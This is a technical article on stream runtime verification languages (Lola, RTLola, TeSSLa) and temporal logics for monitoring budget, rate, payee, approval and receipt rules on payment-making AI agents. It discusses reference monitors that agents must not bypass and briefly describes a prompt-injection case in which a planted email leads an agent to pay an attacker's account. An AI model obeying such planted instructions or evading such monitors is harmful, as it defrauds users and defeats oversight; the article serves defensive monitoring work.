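# Stream runtime verification languages and temporal logics for quantitative rules on AI agents

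## What do budget and argument rules for an AI agent require of a specification language?

Stream runtime verification and temporal logic are two ways to write a rule that a program can check against a running system. In the stream style, a rule is a set of equations that compute new values from the values the system emits, such as a running total from individual payments. In the temporal-logic style, a rule is a formula with operators such as "always" and "once in the past", which a recorded history either satisfies or violates. Both styles are older than today's AI agents, and engineers have used them to monitor drones, network traffic and the handling of phone data.

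AI agents now raise the same need because they spend money and act on accounts. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran a budget, across 21 software frameworks for building agents. A retry loop that spends a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before an operator notices. The incidents come from public GitHub issues, so they show that the failure recurs across independent projects, but not how common it is. These agents spent the money on their own model calls, but a limit on payments to other people has the same form. Payment standards already provide for such limits. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an "open" payment mandate holds the user's constraints, such as a budget, for purchases that an agent makes on its own.

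### Tool calls, traces and monitors

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool-using agent as a large language model (LLM) that can call functions and chooses which ones to call, with what arguments and in what order. Each of these is a tool call. In the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, a tool call is a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments, such as `get_weather` with the location New York. The tool returns a result, in this case a line of text with the temperature. Payments work the same way. The call `pay(A, 40)` sends the amount 40 to payee A.

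The trace is the time-stamped sequence of events that an agent produces: tool calls with their arguments, tool results and user approvals. It excludes the model's internal reasoning. A monitor is a program that reads the trace event by event and reports either whether a rule holds or a computed value, such as the total spent. A monitor performs enforcement if it checks a proposed call before it runs and blocks the call if it would break a rule. Security engineers call this kind of monitor a reference monitor. *VIGIL* (2026) applies the term to agents, where operators must be able to trust the monitor and the agent must be unable to bypass it.

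Checking a trace is a much smaller task than proving something about the agent. Model checking takes a mathematical model of a system and decides whether a property holds on every execution of that model (Bollig 2026, *Runtime Verification*). Runtime verification examines only the actual execution, so it works without a model. An LLM agent is close to what Bollig calls a black box, since its next call may depend on the text of an email it has just read. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes whole-system proof as currently impractical for software that contains a language model, and treats monitoring as a complement to proof, not a replacement.

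The drawback of runtime monitoring is that it covers only what the agent has done so far, so a trace with no violation up to minute 29 gives no assurance about minute 30. Some verdicts also stay open for a while, so Bollig's monitors can return a question mark as well as true or false. While a receipt is outstanding, the question mark is the only correct answer to whether every payment gets its receipt. Similarly, one payment too many permanently refutes "the total never exceeds 100", but no finite period of compliance confirms it while the agent can still act.

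### One trace and five rules

Suppose an agent pays bills for a user. It looks up payees, gets approvals, makes payments, and receives receipts. Its full trace below shows two running values beside the events. No events arrive after minute 70.

| Minute | Event | Total paid | Payments in the last 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lookup returns payees A and B | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | approve(A, 40) | 0 | 0 |
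| 2 | pay(A, 40) | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | receipt | 40 | 1 |
| 30 | pay(A, 40) | 80 | 2 |
| 33 | receipt | 80 | 2 |
| 54 | approve(B, 30) | 80 | 2 |
| 55 | pay(B, 30) | 110 | 3 |
| 58 | receipt | 110 | 3 |
| 69 | approve(C, 10) | 110 | 2 |
| 70 | pay(C, 10) | 120 | 3 |

The user has five rules for this agent, and the trace breaks every one of them.

| Rule | Requirement | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Payments total at most 100 | Minute 55: the total reaches 110 |
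| Rate | At most two payments in any 60 minutes | Minute 55: third payment in 53 minutes |
| Payee | Pay only payees that a lookup returned | Minute 70: no lookup returned C |
| Approval | Each payment uses up one approval of that payee and amount | Minute 30: the payment at minute 2 used up the only approval |
| Receipt | A receipt arrives within 10 minutes of each payment | Minute 80: nothing has followed the payment at minute 70 |

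These times apply when each rule is checked separately and the monitor only observes. Enforcement would make the rules interact. If the monitor blocked the unapproved payment at minute 30, the total would be 70 at minute 55 and 80 at minute 70, and the agent would never break the budget or the rate limit.

Inspecting calls one at a time cannot reveal these failures. The payments at minutes 2 and 30 are identical, yet only the one at minute 30 breaks the approval rule. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same property. In both, the agent reads an inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number the transaction lookup returned. In the other, it goes to an attacker's account, whose number appears only in the text of a planted email.

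The example trace is also better documented than most real ones. Kekatos and colleagues examined three public collections of recorded agent runs and found no clock times in any of them. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in an agent's input, none of the 6,899 runs they checked contains an explicit approval. The rate, receipt and approval rules can't be checked on such records in any language, because the data they refer to is missing.

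### Four ways to write a rule

"Temporal logic" covers languages of very different power. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, call it the dominant specification language in LLM-agent verification, and they list six systems that target its simplest common form, linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL joins true-or-false statements with operators about order:

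```
always (pay → once approve)
```

The formula means that whenever a payment occurs, an approval has occurred at or before that time. It is written in past-time LTL, which suits monitors because the verdict at each event depends only on events the monitor has already read. The formula holds on the entire example trace, even at minute 30, because the approval from minute 1 never expires. It also doesn't connect the approval to the payment, since "pay" records only that some payment happened, without payee or amount.

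Metric temporal logic (MTL) is LTL with time bounds on its operators. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, write a formula for the policy that a system which processes a user's data must notify the user within 30 days. The same pattern fits receipts:

```
always not ((not receipt) since[more than 10 minutes ago] pay)
```

The formula means that there is never a payment more than 10 minutes old with no receipt since. Without the 10-minute bound, the formula is plain LTL, and its truth no longer depends on the time stamps. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that shows what time bounds add. On traces of medical-evacuation missions, a reference monitor reported violations at six points. A second tool, DejaVu, checked the same rules without their time limits and flagged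 five of the six. At the remaining point, every required clearance was present and only the elapsed time was wrong.

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables and quantifiers over data:

```
always, for all p and a:  pay(p, a) → once returned(p)
```

The formula means that whenever the agent pays someone, whatever the amount, a lookup has returned that same payee. The variable p carries the payee from one event to the other. The formula holds for A and B and fails at minute 70, where p is C. Kekatos and colleagues check bank transfers with a formula of almost the same form.

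Past-time LTL has no numeric aggregation, as *SoK* points out, so a rule about a quantity needs a finite encoding (such as one statement for each possible total), a first-order logic with aggregation, or a stream language. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) extends the first-order logic MFOTL with sums, counts and averages modelled on the database language SQL, in order to express a fraud rule that a user must not withdraw more than $10,000 within 31 days.

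In *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) run a 30-day version of that rule on a small log. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and the tool prints the time, the total of 12,000 and Alice's name. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in two parts 40 days apart, and the tool prints nothing about him.

A stream specification starts from the arithmetic. The budget rule takes three lines in the notation of RTLola, a stream language, and follows the pattern of a counter in Torfah, in *Stream-based Monitors for Real-time Properties*:

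```
input amount: UInt32
output total: UInt32 := total.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + amount
trigger total > 100
```

A stream is a sequence of values over time. The input stream `amount` receives a value with each payment. The middle line is a stream equation that adds the new amount to the previous total. The offset of -1 refers to the previous step, and the default of 0 is used when there is no previous step. The trigger is a Boolean stream that signals a violation when it is true. On the example trace, the inputs are 40, 40, 30 and 10, the totals are 40, 80, 110 and 120, and the trigger first becomes true at the third payment, in minute 55.

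### What each rule needs

The budget rule requires the monitor to keep only a running total, without tracking times or payees. The rate limit requires a count of payments over a time window, because payments more than 60 minutes old must be excluded. Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly to test a similar rule that allows at most two commands to a device within six hours. On a log with commands at hours 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40, the tool flagged only the one at hour 5.

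For the payee rule, a monitor must remember a value from an earlier result and compare it with the argument of a later call. Neither arithmetic nor a clock helps with that. The approval rule needs the same comparison for both payee and amount, and each payment must also use up an approval. Requiring only that a payment was approved at some earlier point is too weak, as the LTL formula showed at minute 30. One way to express the stronger rule is to count payments and approvals for each combination of payee and amount. The rule fails as soon as payments outnumber approvals for any combination, as they do at minute 30, when the agent has paid A twice with one approval.

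Khan builds a related idea into a library for the programming language Rust. The library represents a budget as a value that code can spend at most once, so the compiler rejects a program that spends it twice. Like a budget, an approval can safely go unused but must not be reused.

The receipt rule depends on an event that never arrives. The MTL formula above holds at every event in the trace, including the one at minute 70, and no later event arrives to trigger another evaluation. A monitor that evaluates the formula only when events arrive therefore never reports the failure at minute 80. Rewriting the rule to look forward from each payment does not fix this, because MonPoly delays its verdict on such a rule until it has read the later events.

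A clock has to trigger the check. A stream can have its own rate. For example, one of Torfah's streams counts the GPS readings from the last two seconds once per second and raises an alarm when there are fewer than ten. Regular "tick" events in the trace would trigger the check for the MTL formula.

### Where the two styles stand

Torfah places languages for writing monitors on a range from temporal logics to general-purpose programming languages. A tool can automatically build a monitor from a temporal logic formula, with a guarantee that the monitor matches the formula and a known limit on its memory, but the result is only true or false. A monitor written by hand in a general-purpose language can compute anything, but it comes with no guarantee about its memory or correctness.

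In Khan's experiments, a four-line Python counter kept a single agent within its budget cap in all 30 runs, as did the Rust library. Python accepts a counter with or without proper locking, but when an agent delegated work to several others at once, the counter without it overspent in all 30 runs and the properly locked one in none.

Stream languages lie between the two ends. They allow arithmetic over rich data, and a tool can often compute a memory limit from the equations before the monitor runs. For the budget specification above, the monitor needs to store one number, however long the agent works.

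LTL and MTL fit Torfah's description of temporal logic well. MFOTL with sums fits it less well, because MonPoly returns names and amounts rather than only a verdict, and Basin and colleagues state that in the worst case its memory grows with the length of the trace. That puts it nearer the middle of the range, next to the stream languages. Stream languages lose some of their guarantees on the harder rules. Torfah notes that a sliding time window has no general memory limit if events can arrive at any rate, and that a stream with a separate copy for each user or payee has a limit for each copy but not for the whole monitor. For the payee rule, a correct monitor in either style has to remember every payee that a lookup has returned, and that list can grow for as long as the agent runs.

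## How do Lola, RTLola and TeSSLa compute outputs from inputs?

In Lola, RTLola and TeSSLa, a specification is a set of equations, and the monitor computes output streams that make all of them true. The languages differ mainly in when a stream has a value. In Lola, every stream has a value at every step. In RTLola, a stream gets a value when certain inputs arrive or when a clock ticks. In TeSSLa, every value carries its own time stamp, and an equation can produce an event at a time when no input arrived. These definitions determine the languages' memory limits and the cases where those limits fail.

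### Lola: one value per stream at every step

*LOLA* (D'Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2005) introduced Lola for synchronous systems such as hardware circuits, where every signal has a value at every tick of a shared clock. A Lola specification has one equation for each output stream. The right-hand side can contain constants, names of streams, functions such as addition or if-then-else, and offsets. The offset `s[k, c]` is the value of stream s k positions from the current one, or the default c if that position lies outside the trace. A positive k refers to a future position. The RTLola equivalent of `total[-1, 0]` is `total.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0)`.

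With positions numbered from 0 to N − 1, four rules give the value of any expression at position j:

```
constant  c        at j  =  c
stream    s        at j  =  s(j)
function  f(a, b)  at j  =  f(a at j, b at j)
offset    s[k, c]  at j  =  s(j + k) if 0 ≤ j + k < N, otherwise c
```

A set of output streams solves the specification if each stream equals the right-hand side of its equation at every position. Only the offsets refer to other positions, while the functions combine values at a single position. Sánchez (2018), in *Online and Offline Stream Runtime Verification of Synchronous Systems*, calls this separation the fundamental idea of the approach. It lets algorithms that check true-or-false temporal formulas also compute counts and averages, because only the functions change.

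A resettable counter, adapted from Bozzelli and Sánchez (2015), in *Foundations of Boolean Stream Runtime Verification*, shows the rules at work:

```
cnt := if approve then 0 else cnt[-1, 0] + (if pay then 1 else 0)
```

The input `approve` is true at approvals and `pay` at payments, so `cnt` counts the payments since the last approval. In the example trace, each event takes one position.

| Position | Minute | Event | Previous `cnt` | Calculation | `cnt` |
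|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | lookup | none, so default 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | approve(A, 40) | 0 | reset | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | pay(A, 40) | 0 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | receipt | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | pay(A, 40) | 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 33 | receipt | 2 | 2 + 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 54 | approve(B, 30) | 2 | reset | 0 |

The counter reaches 2 at minute 30, when the agent pays A a second time on one approval. A trigger on `cnt > 1` would catch that payment, but it would not cover the full approval rule. It doesn't check payees or amounts, and it would miss a payment with no approval before it, because that payment would only bring the counter to 1.

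The offset −1 refers to the previous event, however long ago it occurred. At position 3 that event was three minutes earlier, and at position 4 it was 25 minutes earlier. A Lola rule about minutes therefore needs the time stamps as an additional numeric input stream.

### Equations with no solution, or with several

Lola equations are constraints, so their order doesn't matter, but a set of them can fail to determine an answer. The equation `y := not y` has no solution, since no truth value equals its own opposite. A more likely mistake in a budget rule is this one:

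```
ok := ok and (total <= 100)
```

`ok` should stay true until the total exceeds 100, but its equation lacks an offset. Wherever the total is at most 100, the equation reduces to `ok = ok`, which both true and false satisfy. This happens at the first seven positions of the example trace, so 128 output streams satisfy the specification. The corrected equation, `ok := ok[-1, true] and (total <= 100)`, has one solution, which is true up to minute 54 and false from minute 55.

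Lola rules out both faults by testing the specification before any trace exists. The test uses a dependency graph with one node per stream. If the equation for a mentions b at offset k, the graph has an arrow from a to b with weight k, or weight 0 if there is no offset. A specification is well-formed if no walk along the arrows returns to its starting point with a total weight of zero. Both faulty equations have an arrow of weight 0 from a stream to itself. In the corrected equation and the resettable counter, that arrow has weight −1.

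The test also has to consider walks that combine several loops. The equation `y := y[-1, 0] + y[1, 0]` has one loop of weight −1 and another of weight +1. A walk that follows both has total weight zero, and the definition is circular because the value at position 5 depends on the value at position 6, which depends on the value at position 5.

Sánchez proves that every well-formed specification has exactly one solution for any input. The proof uses a larger graph with a node for each stream at each position. A cycle in this graph would return to the same stream at the same position, so its offsets would add up to zero, which well-formedness rules out. Without cycles, the values can be ordered so that each depends only on inputs, defaults and values before it in this order, and the monitor can compute them one after another.

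The dependency-graph test is stricter than necessary. It rejects `s := s and not s`, although that equation has exactly one solution, false everywhere. For rich data types, no exact test exists in general, because it is undecidable whether a specification always has exactly one solution. The dependency-graph test is fast even for large specifications.

### How many values a Lola monitor stores

An online monitor receives one position at a time. At each position, it records the inputs and the equation for each output, substitutes the values it already has, and simplifies. An equation that simplifies to a value is resolved, and the monitor keeps the others for later positions. It then discards the values that no later equation will use.

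References to the future can make the waiting list long. Take the receipt rule without its ten-minute limit, so that every payment needs a receipt at some later point. It has the same form as a request-and-grant rule in D’Angelo and colleagues, and one way to write it looks forward:

```
answered := receipt or answered[1, false]
trigger pay and not answered
```

At minute 54, the value of `answered` depends on its value at minute 55, which depends on its value at minute 58. The receipt at minute 58 resolves all three. If a thousand events passed without a receipt, the monitor would store a thousand unresolved equations. A specification that looks backward avoids this:

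```
waiting := not receipt and (pay or waiting[-1, false])
ended   := false[1, true]
trigger ended and waiting
```

Here `waiting` is true while a receipt is outstanding, and the monitor stores only the previous value of `waiting`. `ended` is true only at the last position, where the offset points past the end of the trace and yields the default. Both versions report the missing receipt for the payment to C, but only at the end of the trace.

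The two cases also differ in their dependency graphs. The forward-looking version has a loop of weight +1, and a walk can go around it any number of times, so there is no limit on how long the monitor may have to wait. If a well-formed specification has no cycle with positive total weight, the wait has a limit that follows from the equations alone. In one example from D’Angelo and colleagues, a stream s3 refers four positions ahead to s2, s2 refers two ahead to s1, and s1 refers one ahead to an input. The monitor therefore resolves s3 at most seven positions late. The stream s1 also refers back seven positions to s3. This creates a cycle, but the cycle's total weight is 4 + 2 − 7 = −1, so the limit still holds.

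The largest backward offset limits how many past values of a stream the monitor must store. If no equation refers more than three positions back to a stream, the monitor can discard that stream's older values. The total number of stored values and equations across all streams therefore has a limit that depends on the specification and not on the length of the trace.

In practice, this condition excludes little. D’Angelo and colleagues translated industrial checks for the PCI bus, a standard connection inside computers, into a specification with 161 output streams. They removed its three positive cycles by rewriting equations. They left three positive cycles in a second specification, for a memory controller, but the monitor still processed a million simulation steps in 34 seconds on hardware of the time.

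The restriction does not apply to a finished log. Sánchez shows that a monitor can check any well-formed specification on a stored trace by reading it forwards and backwards a fixed number of times. The monitor writes intermediate streams to storage, and its working memory does not grow with the trace's length.

These results limit the number of stored values but not the size of each value. Sánchez assumes that every value fits into one register. A running total usually fits easily, since even a total in the billions needs only a few bytes. Other integers grow quickly. D'Angelo and colleagues store a stack of zeros and ones in a single integer, doubling it to add an entry and halving it to remove one, so the integer grows by one bit per entry. If a stream's values are sets, such as the payees returned so far, each set also counts as one stored value, however many members it has.

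### RTLola: evaluation by events and by the clock

An agent's trace doesn't fit Lola's shared clock very well. A Lola monitor needs a filler value for `amount` at every event that isn't a payment, because events such as receipts have no amount. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017) extended Lola to RTLola, where input streams receive values independently, at irregular times.

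The specification must then define when each output gets a new value. By default, RTLola evaluates an output when all the inputs it depends on receive a value at the same moment, as Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*. This works for a running total, which depends only on `amount`. But suppose the user can also change the budget while the agent runs, through a second input, `limit`. RTLola would then compare `total` with `limit` only when a payment and a new limit arrived together, which may never happen. If it never does, the specification will pass RTLola's checks but never raise an alarm.

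The remedy has two parts, which the line for `exceeded` shows:

```
input amount: UInt32
input limit: UInt32
output total := total.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + amount
output exceeded @(amount || limit) := total.hold(or: 0) > limit.hold(or: 100)
trigger exceeded "Budget exceeded"
```

The condition after the `@` sign makes RTLola evaluate the stream when either input arrives. The `hold` operator fetches the latest value of a stream, however old it is, or a default if the stream has no value yet. If the user lowered the limit to 70 at minute 40 of the example trace, the trigger would fire at once, because the total would already be 80. With `@amount` alone, it would not fire until the next payment, at minute 55.

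RTLola's type checker catches a related mistake, in which `exceeded` runs at every payment but reads `limit` directly, without `hold`. The checker rejects this specification because a payment can arrive without a new limit. One event-driven stream may read another directly only if the other is certain to have a new value at that moment.

Triggers can carry a message for the operator, and no other stream can read them. Like other outputs, they can be event-driven or periodic. A periodic stream has a fixed rate, such as `@1Hz` or `@12min`, and RTLola evaluates it whether or not any input arrives. Baumeister and colleagues point out that without periodic streams, a monitor could not detect that a system had frozen, because the monitor would stop producing results too.

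*StreamLAB*, by Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes an RTLola tool that times periodic streams by the computer's clock during live monitoring and by the events' timestamps when it reads a log. Before processing each event in a log, the tool runs any periodic evaluations that are due. If the log ends at minute 70, no later event triggers an evaluation at minute 80.

### Sliding windows and their buckets

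A sliding window combines all the values of a stream over a recent period, for example by counting them. This specification counts the payments of the last 60 minutes, once every 12 minutes:

```
input amount: UInt32
output recent @12min := amount.aggregate(over: 60min, using: count)
trigger recent > 2
```

The simplest implementation stores every payment until it is 60 minutes old, so the memory it needs has no upper limit. RTLola instead divides time into buckets, which its developers call panes. Each bucket is as long as the interval between two evaluations, so this window has five 12-minute buckets. The monitor keeps one number per bucket and discards the individual payments.

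| Minutes | 0–12 | 12–24 | 24–36 | 36–48 | 48–60 | 60–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At minute 60, the first five buckets add up to 3 and the trigger fires. At minute 72, the monitor subtracts the oldest bucket and adds the newest, which gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. It needs to store five numbers, regardless of how many payments the agent makes per hour.

Buckets work only for functions whose partial results can be combined. Faymonville and colleagues require that the function can process each value separately, merge the results in any grouping, and then apply a final step. Counts, sums and maximums qualify. The monitor cannot subtract the oldest bucket from a maximum, so it takes the largest value in the remaining buckets. An average qualifies if each bucket stores a sum and a count, with the division as the final step. The median does not qualify, as Torfah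 notes, because the medians of two buckets don't determine the median of their combined values.

This saving makes the monitor less accurate. The agent breaks the rate rule at minute 55, but the monitor reports it at minute 60. The monitor can also miss a violation. If the agent makes payments only at minutes 2, 30 and 61, it makes three within 59 minutes, but the monitor finds only two in the window when it evaluates the rule at minute 60 and only two at minute 72. Torfah also warns about evaluation intervals that are too coarse. Shorter intervals reduce the error but need more buckets, with one evaluation per minute requiring 60.

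Evaluating the window at each payment would remove the delay, and Torfah shows windows in event-driven streams. But StreamLAB allows windows only in periodic streams, because the storage limit depends on a fixed evaluation rate. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) states the same requirement for RTLola. Under that restriction, a window can detect a broken rate limit soon afterwards but cannot check a payment when the agent proposes it.

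RTLola can calculate a storage limit in advance for three common types of stream access. For a past offset, the limit is the largest offset at which any equation reads the stream. For a periodic window over irregular inputs, it is the number of buckets, provided the function can merge partial results. For a window over a periodic stream, it is the number of values that fit in the window. This last limit holds even for a median, which has no limit over irregular inputs.

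RTLola can also express these limits in bytes, because all of its types have a fixed size. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* calculates them by multiplying the largest offset by the size of the type. The running total therefore needs one value of four bytes. Fixed sizes avoid the problem in Lola's theorem that integers take more memory as they grow, but they also mean that a `UInt32` can't hold a total above about 4.29 billion.

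StreamLAB needs some memory beyond the stream values. Faymonville and colleagues estimate this at up to one kilobyte per stream and ten kilobytes overall for reasonably small expressions. In their test on simulated drone flights, StreamLAB processed 432,961 events in 0.67 seconds and used 16 megabytes in total, including the program itself. *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), an overview, still lists memory limits that are independent of running time among the basic requirements for a monitor.

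### TeSSLa: streams of time-stamped events

*TeSSLa* (Convent, Hungerecker and colleagues, 2018) defines a language built from six operators. A TeSSLa stream is a sequence of events, each with a time stamp and a value, and different streams can have events at different times. In the examples below, `pay` has an event for each payment in the example trace, with the amount as its value, and `receipt` has an event with the value 0 for each receipt. The results list each event as a minute and a value.

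| Operator | Meaning | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nil` | A stream without events | `nil` | No events |
| `unit` | One event at time 0 that carries no data | `unit` | An event at 0 |
| `lift(f)` | Applies the function f to the values at each moment | `lift(double)(pay)` | 2: 80, 30: 80, 55: 60, 70: 20 |
| `time` | Replaces each value with its time stamp | `time(pay)` | 2: 2, 30: 30, 55: 55, 70: 70 |
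| `last(a, b)` | At each event of b, gives the latest strictly earlier value of a | `last(pay, receipt)` | 5: 40, 33: 40, 58: 30 |
| `delay(d, r)` | Produces an event after the waiting time in d, unless an event on r resets the timer | Explained below | |

When `lift` combines two streams and only one of them has an event, the function receives a "no event" marker for the other. It can also return that marker and so produce no event. This is enough to define `merge(x, y)`, which contains the events of both streams and prefers x when both have one at the same time. A counter for payments then takes one line:

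```
count := merge(last(count, pay) + 1, 0)
```

The 0 stands for a stream with a single event of value 0 at time 0, which gives the counter its starting value. At minute 2, `last` returns the earlier value 0, and the counter becomes 1. It becomes 2 at minute 30, 3 at minute 55 and 4 at minute 70. Between payments, the stream has no events. If the equation adds the amount instead of 1, it computes the running total.

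The definition doesn't count an event at time 0, because `last` has no earlier counter value to return and `merge` therefore outputs 0. A lookup counter defined the same way would stay at 0 on the example trace, where the only lookup happens at minute 0.

### What the least fixed point means

The equation for `count` has `count` on both sides. A fixed point is a stream that satisfies such an equation, so substituting it into the right-hand side gives the same stream back. TeSSLa takes the least fixed point, which is the one with the least information, not the smallest numbers.

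The monitor can build this stream in rounds, starting with no part of `count` known. It first derives from the equation that the value at time 0 is 0. From that and the input, it derives that nothing happens until minute 2, when the value becomes 1. It then uses the value at minute 2 to derive the value at minute 30, and so on. Each round extends the known part of the stream without changing earlier results. The least fixed point contains exactly what the monitor can derive this way.

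The least fixed point always exists, even for a circular definition. In Lola, `y := not y` has no solution. The corresponding TeSSLa equation has a least fixed point, but the monitor can never determine any part of that stream, because computing its value at any moment requires already knowing that value. TeSSLa therefore has its own well-formedness test, which requires every cycle in the dependency graph to pass through the first argument of a `last` or a `delay`. Both operators use only strictly earlier values of that argument. Convent and colleagues prove that a well-formed specification has exactly one fixed point. The counter passes the test because its only cycle goes through the first argument of `last`.

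New input can extend the output but not change what has already been computed, so an online monitor can report each result immediately. The monitor needs at most one memory cell for each `last` and each `delay`, as long as all data types have a bounded size. As in Lola, a set that keeps growing violates that condition.

### How delay creates an event without input

Five of the six operators produce events only at times that already occur in the input, or at time 0. The exception is `delay`. With a helper, `const(10)`, that replaces every value in a stream with 10, one line covers the missing receipt, measuring time in minutes:

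```
late := delay(const(10)(pay), merge(pay, receipt))
```

The payment at minute 2 sets a timer for minute 12, and the receipt at minute 5 cancels it. The receipts at minutes 33 and 58 cancel the next two timers. The payment at minute 70 sets a timer for minute 80, and nothing cancels it. The stream `late` therefore has only one event, at minute 80, although the input contains no event at that time.

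The monitor still needs a clock, because it can produce this event only after it has confirmed that no receipt arrived before minute 80. The line also handles only one outstanding payment at a time, since a second payment at minute 75 would restart the timer and erase the earlier deadline.

A `delay` can also restart itself. Convent and colleagues define a stream that produces an event every five time units without any input, because each event sets the timer for the next one. But if each waiting time is half the previous one, a specification produces infinitely many events within a finite period. No algorithm can recognise all such specifications in advance, and the designers chose to allow them rather than restrict `delay` further.

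RTLola can achieve a similar result with streams that start and stop while the monitor runs, as Baumeister and colleagues show. If a periodic stream starts when a payment occurs, RTLola first evaluates it one full period later, so the stream acts as a timer. The specification fixes the period, whereas a TeSSLa equation can calculate the waiting time from the data.

### The three languages compared

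| | Lola | RTLola | TeSSLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock model | Every stream has a value at every step | Inputs arrive independently; outputs follow events or a fixed period | Each stream has events at its own times |
| Treatment of time | Order of positions only | Real-time windows and periods | Time stamps are values; `delay` creates new ones |
| Data types | Any type with computable functions, including sets and stacks | Types of fixed size, such as Booleans, integers and floating-point numbers | Any type, but constant memory only for types of bounded size |
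| Future references | Allowed; the number of stored values has a limit if there are no positive cycles | Shown by Torfah; the tutorial by Baumeister and colleagues describes only past offsets | None |

Striver, a related language, defines each output stream with two expressions, one for when it may have events and one for its values. It also allows references to future events. Copilot, another related language, is synchronous like Lola and generates C monitors that run in constant time and memory.

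The difference in clock models matters less for agent rules than the table suggests. *Synchronous and Asynchronous Stream Runtime Verification* (Sánchez, 2021) shows that Lola can imitate an asynchronous language by taking one step per arriving event and filling the other streams with an explicit "no event" value. If outputs occur only when inputs do, this is as efficient as the original asynchronous monitor. The budget, rate, payee and approval rules meet that condition because a verdict can change only when the agent pays.

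The receipt rule also needs a clock. Adding a step for every millisecond would provide one but would turn the 11 events of the example trace into 4.2 million steps. Timeouts at moments known in advance need fewer steps, because the monitor can add steps for those moments only. TeSSLa's `delay` also lets a specification calculate waiting times while it runs, and Sánchez knows of no way to translate this into a synchronous language.

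## What can stream equations express that temporal logic cannot, and the reverse?

Every past-time LTL formula translates mechanically into a few Lola equations. The reverse translation fails because an equation can use its own earlier values in ways that no LTL operator can, and can compute with numbers and sets. Some newer temporal logics add these abilities. Temporal logic can also make statements about an endless future. Stream languages leave these statements out, and no monitor could decide them.

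### From a formula to equations

Each operator of past-time LTL corresponds to one equation:

| Formula | Meaning | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| `previously a` | a was true at the previous event | `y := a[-1, false]` |
| `once a` | a is true now or was true at some earlier event | `y := a or y[-1, false]` |
| `a since b` | b was true at some event, and a has been true at every event after it | `y := b or (a and y[-1, false])` |

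According to the equation for "since", the formula "a since b" is true now if b is true now, or if a is true now and the formula was true at the previous event. Bozzelli and Sánchez give an equation for every LTL operator, and the versions above simplify theirs slightly.

A longer formula takes one equation per operator, starting from the innermost. This one requires a new approval between any two payments:

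```
always (pay → previously ((not pay) since approve))
```

Its translation has three equations, and a trigger takes the place of "always":

```
open := approve or (not pay and open[-1, false])
prev := open[-1, false]
ok   := not pay or prev
trigger not ok
```

| Minute | Event | `open` | `prev` | `ok` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lookup | false | false | true |
| 1 | approve(A, 40) | true | false | true |
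| 2 | pay(A, 40) | false | true | true |
| 5 | receipt | false | false | true |
| 30 | pay(A, 40) | false | false | false |

The trigger fires at minute 30, catching a violation that the simpler formula `always (pay → once approve)` misses. The stricter formula wrongly rejects the second payment if the user approves two payments in a row and the agent then makes both.

Every past-time LTL formula can be translated into a Boolean stream specification whose size grows in proportion to the formula. The monitor stores at most one Boolean value for each past operator.

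### Even and odd

The converse fails for a very simple specification. This stream is true whenever the agent has made an even number of payments so far:

```
even := if pay then not even[-1, true] else even[-1, true]
```

Bozzelli and Sánchez call an equation of this form a latch. On the example trace, `even` is true at first, becomes false at minute 2, true at minute 30, false at minute 55 and true at minute 70.

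No past-time LTL formula has these values. To see why, take a trace that consists only of payments. On such a trace, the truth value of every formula stops changing after some number of events:

- A basic statement such as `pay` never changes.
- If a and b have settled, combinations with "and", "or" and "not" have settled too, and `previously a` settles one event later.
- If a and b have settled, the equation for `a since b` gives true forever when b is true and false forever when both are false. When only a is true, it repeats its previous value forever.

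A formula combines finitely many operators, so its value also eventually stops changing. But `even` changes at every payment, because its equation negates the stream's previous value. The equations for "once" and "since" can only carry the previous value forward.

Bozzelli and Sánchez prove that Boolean Lola recognises exactly the regular languages. A regular language is a set of traces that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can recognise. For equations that only look back, it is easy to see why Boolean Lola recognises only regular languages. Such a specification stores a fixed number of Booleans, and k Booleans have at most 2^k combinations, so an automaton with that many states can recognise the same traces. To show that Boolean Lola recognises every regular language, the proof represents each state of an automaton by a Boolean stream.

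Here, a specification "recognises" a trace if its equations have a solution for that trace. Having no solution, which would be a fault in a monitor, is therefore how a specification rejects a trace. For example, the equation `y := if E then y else not y` has a solution only if E is true at every position.

LTL recognises fewer languages than stream equations do, even with future operators. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2019) cites Kamp's theorem of 1968, which states that LTL has the same expressive power as first-order logic with an order on positions. On finite traces, that logic defines only the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that can be described using union, concatenation and complement, without the star operator for unlimited repetition. LTL therefore cannot define the set of traces with an even number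 of payments, which is regular but not star-free.

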